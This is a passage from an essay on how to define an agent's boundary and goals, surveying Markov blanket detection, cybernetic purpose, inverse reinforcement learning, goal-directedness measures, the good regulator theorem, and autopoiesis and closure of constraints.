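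The parts inside the causal border may not be enough to produce an action. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) simulated creatures that move sideways to catch or avoid falling blocks. Each creature's brain has up to eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. The researchers let the creatures evolve for 30,000 generations and traced the causes of their movements. In creatures with only one sensor, which needed more memory, the hidden units had a larger share in directly causing movements.

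This measures how far an action originates inside the creature, but Juel and colleagues had already decided what counted as the creature. Its sensors receive nothing from the rest of its brain, and its motors send nothing back. The reasoning that excluded Carol would also place the sensors and motors outside the causal border, and what remained inside could neither detect a block nor move towards it.

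### Looking for the simplest account

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, admit that the definition of a Markov blanket is "too expansive to be of practical use", because every tiny element has a blanket at every moment. Other writers had narrowed the definition by requiring a blanket to keep the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this rule excludes flames and living things, whose matter is always changing, and still counts any stretch of an unlit fuse as an object.

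They also use blankets that hold over a system's history rather than at a single moment. Suppose two offices communicate only through a messenger, who brought both the same rumour this morning and is now carrying an invoice. Both offices are acting on the rumour, so someone who knows only about the invoice can still learn about one office by watching the other. The messenger is therefore not a blanket at this moment, but is a blanket over the whole day, because someone who knows everything the messenger has carried learns nothing more about one office by watching the other.

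Beck and Ramstead choose among the many possible blankets by preferring the one that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. Their algorithm takes repeated measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden quantities drive these measurements: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object. The next value of s may depend only on the current s and b, the next value of z only on the current z and b, and the next value of b on all three. The object and the environment therefore affect each other only through the boundary.

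The algorithm labels each element as object, boundary or environment at each moment. An element's label may change over time, but not directly from object to environment. The algorithm estimates the labels and hidden quantities, then fits the laws that govern them, and repeats these two steps. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run that scored best on an approximation to Bayesian model evidence. The output is a history of labels and a set of laws.

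They tested it on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and a ball swinging in from one side knocks one out on the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm often found one of two other solutions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are moving, so it jumps from side to side. In the other, the balls that swing out on one side are the object, those that swing out on the other are the environment, and the still balls are the boundary.

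Beck and Ramstead are pleased that people also see Newton's cradle either as a pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. They want the algorithm to produce compact descriptions, but also to agree largely with human intuition, so they are partly testing it against cases they already accept, as a particularist would.

The burning fuse was the clearest success. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with one piece of boundary in front of it and another behind, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. This result matters because Friston had once said that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket. In some runs the algorithm labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but these runs scored worse. Oddly, the quantity that tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment rather than to the flame.

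In the third test, a single point moved chaotically around the two loops of the Lorenz attractor. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. Here the labels distinguish two phases of one thing's behaviour, and swapping "object" and "environment" would lose no information.

The last test used a swarm of simulated particles that settles into a shape like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are stages of the same part, so a person counting the cell's parts would probably count fewer.

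Beck and Ramstead say that this version can't reliably predict what a system will do next, partly because it treats all its laws as linear and so misclassifies more complicated behaviour as noise. They also deny that their labels have "some kind of metaphysical significance". They think a good label makes the observer's data less surprising. So the person who collects the data still has a role, even though nobody draws the boundary by hand.

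### Searching for the boundary and the encoding together

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design, points out that the algorithm finds the best-supported blanket "without any guidance about what the discovered blanket should *mean* or *do*". That is an advantage for someone who wants to avoid the circle, but a designer cares about what the parts of an object do, for example whether a cup's handle stays cool enough to hold.

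*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes searching for a system's boundary and its internal *encoding* at the same time. An encoding groups microscopic states by the differences that matter, as engineers record a memory cell as 0 or 1 and ignore where each electron is. The outside may affect the inside only through the boundary, and the encoding must keep the distinctions the system needs for its work, which reintroduces the goal. The encoding should discard the rest, because a physical system has to expend energy to erase information it did not need.

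The search uses two scores. One, which Fagan calls intelligence, is

χ = W / I

where W is the useful work that the system does on its environment and I is the information that it irreversibly processes. The other divides goal-directed work by the information that the system preserves. The best description of an agent is the combination of boundary and encoding that maximises both scores, and if they favour different boundaries, somebody will have to weigh one against the other.

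Suppose a narrow boundary gives a system that does 6 units of useful work and processes 2 units of information. The first score is then 3. A wider boundary takes in another component, which raises the work to 8 and the information to 4, for a score of 2, so the narrow boundary scores higher. But W depends on the goal, which Fagan says comes from outside the system. Under another goal, the narrow system might still do 6 units of useful work while the wider one did 16. The wider boundary would then score higher, by 4 to 3.

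The score also seems to favour agents that act on things outside themselves. W counts only work on the environment, so if the system is our thermostat's control box, warming the living room counts towards W. If we draw the boundary around the box, the heater and the room, the warm room is inside the system and no longer contributes. The pairing in which a large system keeps itself warm therefore loses because of how Fagan defines the score, before anyone measures anything.

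### What somebody still has to supply

| Method | Variables | Timescale | Score | Threshold or other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket alone | The variables in the network | Single moments or whole histories | None | Which variable is inside, and how large a leak to ignore |
| Friston's 2013 simulation | Particles and their electrochemical effects | When to stop the simulation | How densely particles are connected | Eight internal particles |
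| Krakauer and colleagues | The candidate system and its environment | Length of one step | Prediction with or without knowing the environment | How much prediction makes an individual |
| Integrated information theory | Units and their possible states | Length of one step | Integrated information | The rule that only the highest score counts |
| Beck and Ramstead | What to measure in each element | How often and how long to measure | Model evidence | Maximum number of objects, and how many hidden quantities describe each |
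| Fagan | Candidate parts and physical quantities | Period over which work counts | Work for the information processed or preserved | The goal |

These methods still require a choice, but they move it to an earlier stage. This improves on drawing each boundary by hand, because a researcher can fix the settings once and apply them to many systems, which makes it harder to adjust the result to suit a favourite case. We can also vary a setting to see how much the result depends on it. If the algorithm finds the same flame whether we allow for three objects or 30, that setting has little effect on the flame it finds. For Newton's cradle, the algorithm finds two common solutions even when the settings stay the same, so the researcher has more to decide.

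The results also weaken the circular argument. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds a flame without using any goal, and integrated information theory also defines borders without one, so we don't always need to know what a system is for before we can draw its boundary. But a flame has no obvious goal. And since the definition of a blanket is the same for both of its sides, finding a blanket gives us no reason to say that the thing inside is trying to do anything.

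## Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Suppose someone has settled a system's boundary, perhaps with an algorithm like Beck and Ramstead's, so we know the system's inputs and outputs. If we could then infer its goal from its behaviour, we would have both the boundary and the goal without circular reasoning.

### A torpedo, a clock and a glass of water

The best-known attempt to define purpose by behaviour alone is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics. It starts with an object that an investigator has already separated from its surroundings, and considers only how the object's outputs relate to its inputs. It calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.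 A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and made the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does. A torpedo that has drifted to the left of its target steers right. If the correction is too strong, the torpedo may overshoot further each time. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water to their lips, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

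In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that these definitions cover almost anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so an object that stands still while others move around it is behaving. A roulette wheel, their example of a machine designed to have no purpose, would acquire a purpose if someone weighted it. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January would also have a purpose, because its final condition would coincide with another event.

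In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections. They accepted his example of the weighted wheel and put it with the compass needle in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour.

Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock, because no signal from the new year made it stop. But if feedback means correcting an error, we can't use it to find the goal, because we have to know the goal to recognise an error. Taylor paraphrases feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose that behaviour. We can check for this without knowing the goal, but a marble rolling up the side of a bowl also seems to meet this description.

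Feedback also requires signals from the goal, but the thing sought may be absent. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out in 1918 that someone can hunt for a pin in a room that contains no pin. We also can't define the goal as whatever final condition the behaviour reaches, because that would mean the patient wanted to spill the water.

Even the behaviour of a torpedo that steers by sound fits more than one goal. The torpedo may be heading for the ship or for the loudest noise in the water, and nobody can tell which until the ship tows a louder noisemaker. That experiment would rule out one goal, so we might hope that enough experiments would leave only one.

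### Three explanations of one habit

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out which reward someone is trying to get from how they behave. In 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, which is the problem we met with the rock. Such a reward therefore fits any behaviour, including the varied behaviour that Jørgensen and colleagues require of a non-trivial agent.

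We can exclude constant rewards. If we also assume that people always choose the best action available, watching them in enough different environments will determine their reward, apart from harmless differences of scale.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose the best action, because people make systematic mistakes. They split a policy into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the person's skill and bias. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

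Suppose a man can take the stairs or the lift to his flat, and he always takes the stairs. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the stairs |
| Choose the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the stairs |
| Take the stairs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs |

In the first row, he likes the stairs and acts sensibly. In the second, he dislikes the stairs and reliably does what he likes least. In the third, he has a habit and no preference.

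Watching him for longer doesn't help us choose between the explanations. Suppose he starts taking the lift whenever a friend is in it. If the first explanation gives a lift with a friend in it a reward of 2, the second can give it −2, and they still agree about what he will do. In general, reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner leaves every choice unchanged. We can fit the third explanation to the new behaviour by expanding the habit to "stairs, unless a friend is in the lift".

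The choice between the two rows matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they are interested in whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them and then act on it. A machine that relied on the second row would do the opposite of one that relied on the first. If a reward is only a number in a formula for predicting the man, the second row is just the first with the signs reversed. But suppose a landlord can afford to repair either the stairs or the lift, and the right repair is worth 1 to the man and the wrong one −1. If she tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best outcome. If she guesses wrong, he gets 2 less than the best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is that whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

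Their proof concerns behaviour, so it leaves open how much we could learn by looking inside the brain. A brain scan might show whether the man compares the stairs and the lift at all, which would be evidence about the third row. I don't see how it could separate the first two rows without a further assumption, since a circuit that picks the larger of two numbers also picks the smaller of their negatives.

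### Why simplicity does not choose

We usually reject explanations like the second and third rows because they seem contrived, so we might try preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Any explanation of a policy contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
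2. A short program can also turn a policy into explanations like those in the table. So these explanations are never much longer than the policy.
3. They are therefore always among the simplest explanations available.

For example, suppose the shortest description of everything a woman would do is 1,000,000 bits long, and each of these short programs is 100 bits long. Every explanation of her policy is then at least 999,900 bits long, and explanations like those in the table are at most 1,000,100 bits long. So a sensible explanation, which separates what she wants from the mistakes she makes, can be at most 200 bits shorter than those in the table.

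Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible explanation would be much longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and even change their own minds about it. Choosing one sensible explanation, they argue, therefore adds information that is not in the behaviour. But the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

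The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so appealing to simplicity requires choosing a language first. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, and they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

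They conclude that inferring a goal requires *normative assumptions* about what kinds of reward are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation alone. People often agree about what other people want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Abel and colleagues had said that we need a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones, and this result supports their claim with a proof. The proof assumes that we already know who the person is, which situations they can be in and which actions they can take, so the result applies even when nobody disputes the boundary.

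### Goals as a way of predicting

For Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, so his approach avoids asking which goal it really has. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. Predicting behaviour from a system's composition and the laws of physics is the *physical stance*.

Dennett argued in a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", that goals depend on more than the observer's interpretation. For him, a pattern is real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a driver passes 100 junctions and turns left or right at each one. Listing her turns takes 100 bits. If she follows the shortest route to her office at all but two junctions, someone with a map can state her destination in perhaps 20 bits and identify the two exceptions in about 12 more.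 If she turned at random, no choice by the observer would make such a short description work. However, Dennett allowed that two people may find different patterns in the same data if one accepts more exceptions in return for a simpler rule.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It describes a *device* directly, by a rule that gives its outputs for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but it is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is just to win at Go, while the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep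 the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. If G is the probability of the observed behaviour given that the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and D is its probability given that the system is a device, averaged over possible rules, then Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. The table gives −ln D and −ln G, so a lower number means a better prediction.

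| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

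A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The straight path to the magenta balloon is therefore about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device.

These results mostly match what people would say, but they depend on which goals the observer has listed. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal. Lower scores are better, so it looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent instead. Similarly, the triangle that turns at walls might have counted as an agent if avoiding walls had been on the list.

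We could try to include every goal and every rule that a computer could represent, with shorter ones more probable. But the rules would include a program that works out how to pursue any goal. Adding this program to a device description increases its length by a fixed amount, so the agent description could never be shorter by more than that amount. Penalising device descriptions for computing time as well as length weakens this effect, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for its planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting their length twice. They accept that the answer is subjective, in that it depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

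They also assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. Somebody has therefore drawn the boundary before the test begins.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's idea, but they measure how goal-directed something is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. For their mouse, which sees where the cheese is before it moves, they first ask what it would do at each level of competence if it wanted the cheese. For each success rate, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the mouse. They then pick whichever of these model policies best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

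score = average of [ln(probability that the model gave to the mouse's move) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible moves, here 2.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model goes there with probability 0.8. The average of the first term is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the model predicts it perfectly, so the first term is 0 and the score is 0.69. If the mouse moves at random, the score is 0.

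A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the measure treats an agent that reliably does worst the same as one that reliably does best. The man on the stairs raised the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That seems sensible, but it presumes that the mouse is not defeating its own purposes, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

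The measure also doesn't always distinguish an end from a means. Suppose a woman posts a letter to her aunt, and she can affect whether it arrives only by affecting whether it is in the postbox. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the intermediate step scores at least as high as the final one. So her behaviour is at least as good evidence that she wants letters in postboxes as that she wants her aunt to get them. We could find out which she wants by telling her that the postbox is no longer in use and seeing whether she still puts the letter in it. Kenton and colleagues do something similar in experiments that cut a variable's downstream effects.

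In one of their experiments, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the real one. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff, and the researchers gave it the best policy for reaching a target area of one to four squares. As they enlarged the area, the agent's score for its actual reward fell, because more policies would have done well by chance. But the score stayed high when they searched for the reward that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to want those squares in particular.

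To use the measure, we must first say which variables are the system's decisions and which are the possible targets. This choice matters because every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score if we let its own actions be the target. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's actions from the possible targets. But to exclude them, we must know which variables they are, and that depends on where we draw the boundary.

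Suppose a clockwork mouse always turns left, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If we draw the boundary around the whole toy, its action is the turn and the target is the cheese. It gets the cheese half the time by luck and scores 0. If we draw the boundary around the spring, its action is the push it gives the wheels, and the direction the toy faces is part of the environment. Assuming a spring could push either way, the spring scores 0.69 for the goal of making the toy face left. The toy does the same thing in both cases, but the boundary determines whether facing left is a trivial goal or a real one. So this goal test presupposes a boundary, as the circular argument requires.

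### A controller with two states

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show which parts of a goal-directed description come from the system and which come from the observer. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof covered only some regulators. Virgo and colleagues prove a different version, in which an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

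We can apply their definitions to a small machine. A controller is either on or off, and a room is cold, cool, warm or hot. At each step the room gets one level warmer if the controller is on and one level colder if it is off, but it can't go above hot or below cold. A sensor then reads "low" if the room is cold or cool, which turns the controller on, and "high" if it is warm or hot, which turns it off. The table shows the next state for every combination of controller setting and room temperature.

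| Room now | Next, if the controller is on | Next, if the controller is off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | On, cool | On, cold |
| Cool | Off, warm | On, cold |
| Warm | Off, hot | On, cool |
| Hot | Off, hot | Off, warm |

The *good set* contains the combinations of controller and room that count as success. Suppose we choose every combination in which the room is cool or warm. The system can start in the good set and still leave it, because a warm room becomes hot if the controller is on. A *regulating set* is a group of combinations within the good set that the system never leaves once inside. Here the regulating set is "on and cool" together with "off and warm", each of which leads to the other. The controller is a *good regulator* because at least one such set exists.

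An observer can now use the regulating set to assign beliefs to the controller. The set pairs "on" only with a cool room, so when the controller is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is cool. The controller heats the room, so it should expect a warm room and a "high" reading. The sensor does read "high", the controller turns off, and the observer then interprets it as believing that the room is warm. Its beliefs therefore change as a careful reasoner's would. By the theorem, something is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is currently met.

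The observer supplies the good set. Virgo and colleagues don't expect to find it among the system's physical properties, because it defines what should happen. As examples of observers, they mention a designer who writes a robot's specification and a biologist with a hypothesis about how an organism evolved. If the observer is also an agent, we might ask who supplies its goals.

But the observer can't choose just any goal. There are 16 possible sets of good temperatures, counting the empty set. Wherever our machine starts, it ends up alternating between "on and cool" and "off and warm", so it can regulate only for the four sets that contain both cool and warm. Nobody can consistently interpret this controller as keeping the room hot, and in this sense the pattern is real, as Dennett would say. Still, the behaviour fits four different goals, including the set of all four temperatures, which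 any temperature satisfies.

The narrowest goal that fits this machine's behaviour is a room that is cool or warm, which seems right. But we can't always choose the narrowest goal, because that would make the goal whatever the system ends up doing. Nothing could then fail at its goal, and we would have to say that the patient with the glass of water wanted to spill it.

The observer also chooses the regulating set if there is more than one. Suppose we count every temperature as good. Without changing the wiring, we can keep the same two combinations, and the controller will have definite beliefs about the room. Or we can take all eight, and the controller will never have any idea how warm the room is.

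The definition of a good regulator is also almost symmetric between the agent and its environment. Apart from which of them moves first in each step, we could exchange the two and say that the room regulates the controller. The room would then believe that the controller is on whenever the room is cool, and off whenever the room is warm. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that calling the controller the agent is a stance the observer takes.

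Some of these interpretations aren't worth taking seriously. A doorstop has only one state, so any beliefs we give it never change, yet by the theorem it has a model of the door. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, so the beliefs we attribute to her change with the evidence. They think many real systems fall in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

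They list three choices an observer must make: where to draw the system's boundary, what goal to attribute to the system, and how to interpret it as pursuing that goal. They also suggest removing the need for an observer by studying every possible boundary and goal together, by scoring the choices numerically, or by drawing on biology and defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

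## Whether living things draw their own boundary

Virgo and colleagues' suggestion to base a system's goal on its survival is part of an older attempt to escape the circle. A living thing builds and repairs its own boundary and dies if it stops, so perhaps nobody else has to choose its boundary or its goal. If so, a single process, *self-individuation*, supplies both.

### Kant's tree

Biologists usually trace this idea to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), as Montévil and Mossio (2015) note in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. Kant called a thing a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own matter, and its parts keep one another alive, since the leaves feed the tree that grows them. A wheel in a watch, by contrast, can move other wheels but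 doesn't produce them, and the watch doesn't replace a wheel it loses.

Kant thought we can't make sense of a living thing, such as a tree, without treating its parts as there for the sake of the whole. But he regarded this as a rule for our investigations, which gives us no knowledge of purpose as an objective fact of nature. He held that we never observe the purpose but add it in thought. Many of his successors have tried to show that purpose belongs to the organism rather than the observer.

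### A cell and its membrane

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the circular arrangement *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) divide Maturana and Varela's definition into two requirements. The first is self-production, in which a network of processes makes components that keep regenerating the network. The second is self-distinction, in which the network marks itself off as a separate unit in the space where its processes happen.

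A bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes build fatty molecules, which form a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Suppose the cell has 1,000 copies of a membrane-building enzyme and a tenth of them break down every hour. To keep that number steady, the cell must make 100 new copies an hour, using food that comes in through the membrane. If we tear the membrane, enzymes drift away, repairs slow down and the tear gets worse. If we stop the cell from making the enzyme, the membrane lasts for a while and then begins to leak. Pier Luigi Luisi, a chemist, considers this regeneration from within the most general characteristic of life.

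A crystal in a solution also forms by itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it doesn't remake anything. Di Paolo and colleagues use this example to show that these properties are not enough for autopoiesis. The same reasoning would exclude the pebble that was a problem for the free energy principle.

This gives us a reason to prefer one boundary over another without having to mention a goal. If we draw a line through the middle of the cell, each half lacks things that only the other half makes. If we draw it around the cell and the pond, we include a lot of water that the cell neither makes nor maintains.

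### Three conditions and a regress

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) based their definition of an agent on this tradition. Unlike Abel and colleagues, who borrowed from it, they hold that a boundary drawn from outside doesn't belong to the system. For example, we group a table, pen, lamp and computer as a "workplace" because we find it useful, though nothing about the objects themselves separates them from the rest of the office.

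They support this with a regress. If an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on. They conclude that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. However, the regress shows only that some agents can do without an outside observer, not that all can.

Their second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent is the source of what it does. They considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird uses very little of its own. They also considered statistics, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path down. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

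dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

Here S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment affect each other. The third is asymmetrical because it describes a short period in which the agent's own state changes p, one of the conditions that govern the other two equations. For the diver, p includes whether her feet are on solid ground. Her leg muscles change that by pushing her off the ground, and she then falls under gravity.

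The third condition, normativity, requires the agent to act according to a norm of its own. The examples in *Defining Agency* show why all three conditions are necessary.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norm? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
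| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would produce all three. An individual is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment includes outside processes that the network needs but that don't need the network. The norms are the conditions for keeping the network going, and an agent is a network that adjusts its exchanges with its environment in ways that help maintain the network.

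If this works, it defeats step 5 of the circular argument, the claim that we usually choose a boundary by asking what the system is for, because mutual dependence fixes the boundary, which then determines whose survival sets the goal. It also means we don't have to choose between our two descriptions of the thermostat. Neither the control box nor the whole heated room makes or repairs itself, so neither is an agent, and the goal of 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the dial.

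The definition can apply to more than living things. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) follows the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But the definition begins "among a set of processes", so somebody has to specify which processes are in the set.

### Closure of constraints

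Circular dependence is also too common to pick out organisms by itself. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds. To exclude cases like this, Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes from *constraints*. Something constrains a process, at a given timescale, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under its influence.
2. The features that make the difference stay the same while the process happens.

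Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, and their shape stays the same during the minute or so that blood takes to circulate, although they grow and decay over longer periods. An enzyme changes while it is bound to a molecule but returns to its original form when it releases it, so it is a constraint when we consider the whole reaction but not when we consider only part of it.

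Constraint A depends on constraint B if B constrains a process that produces or repairs the features A needs to function. A set of constraints is *closed* if each one depends directly on another in the set, each has another in the set that depends on it, and the set doesn't split into two closed sets. A simplified bacterium shows how closure produces a boundary.

| Constraint | What it depends on | What depends on it | Inside? |
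|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes, which build proteins | The membrane, which keeps their materials in | The enzyme | Yes |
| Membrane-building enzyme | The ribosomes | The membrane | Yes |
| Membrane | The enzyme | The ribosomes | Yes |
| Rock that shelters the cell from the current | Nothing here | The membrane | No |
| Slime trail behind the cell | The membrane, which releases the slime | Nothing here | No |

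The water cycle fails because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another. The things that constrain them, such as the sun and the ground, lie outside the cycle.

If we watched a mammal for only a minute, its skeleton would look like the rock, because it would support the muscles and nothing would seem to maintain it. Montévil and Mossio therefore want a description that covers timescales from fractions of a second to a substantial part of the animal's life. They also admit that nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints, and recommend taking the largest closed set in the best description available. The heart and lungs maintain each other, for example, but only the whole organism counts as closed. The boundary we draw can therefore move when biologists discover a new dependency. That seems acceptable, since a discovery is a better reason for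 moving a boundary than a change in somebody's interests.

### Why closure is not a Markov blanket

Some supporters of the free energy principle have treated a cell's membrane as its Markov blanket, and the blanket as a statistical version of closure. Di Paolo and colleagues reject both claims. They belong to the *enactive* school, which grew out of work on autopoiesis and studies minds as the activity of self-maintaining bodies. They argue that closure describes which processes produce which others, while a blanket describes what we can still learn about the inside once we know the state of the boundary.

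A cell can be closed even if outside influences, such as gravity and radiation, affect its interior without first changing the membrane. Suppose the membranes of two cells are in the same state, but one cell is next to an X-ray source. We can predict more DNA damage in that cell, so its membrane isn't a blanket, yet both cells may go on making themselves. A supporter of blankets could count the damaged DNA as part of the blanket, but then the blanket would no longer match the membrane, and that match was the reason for comparing them.

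Di Paolo and colleagues also point out that the membrane is part of the network of processes, not its edge. Bacteria have other ways of keeping themselves distinct, such as the CRISPR system, which defends them against viruses that have already entered the cell. The mathematics of the free energy principle assumes that a Markov blanket exists, so it doesn't explain how a system could make one.

Enactivists and proponents of the free energy principle disagree most deeply about how living things change over time. The free energy principle describes systems that settle down until the probability of finding them in each state stops changing. Enactivists think that the relevant variables and the laws relating them can also change over a living thing's history. An infant who learns to walk, for example, makes new movements rather than only her old ones in new proportions.

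Di Paolo and colleagues find a precursor of Friston's argument in a passage that Ashby published in 1962. Ashby wrote that if a large system with fixed laws runs until it settles, and someone then divides what remains into two parts and calls one the organism and the other the environment, the organism will turn out to be remarkably good at surviving. Di Paolo and colleagues say that neither Ashby nor Friston makes clear whether the division is real or made by the observer. They don't claim to have proved that enactive theory and Friston's theory could never be reconciled, and they accept that Friston's methods can be useful for analysing data.

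### A flame and a glider

A candle flame is a harder test case for self-individuation. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame may well be an individual by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. It is probably not an agent, because it doesn't adjust its exchanges with its surroundings to stay alight.

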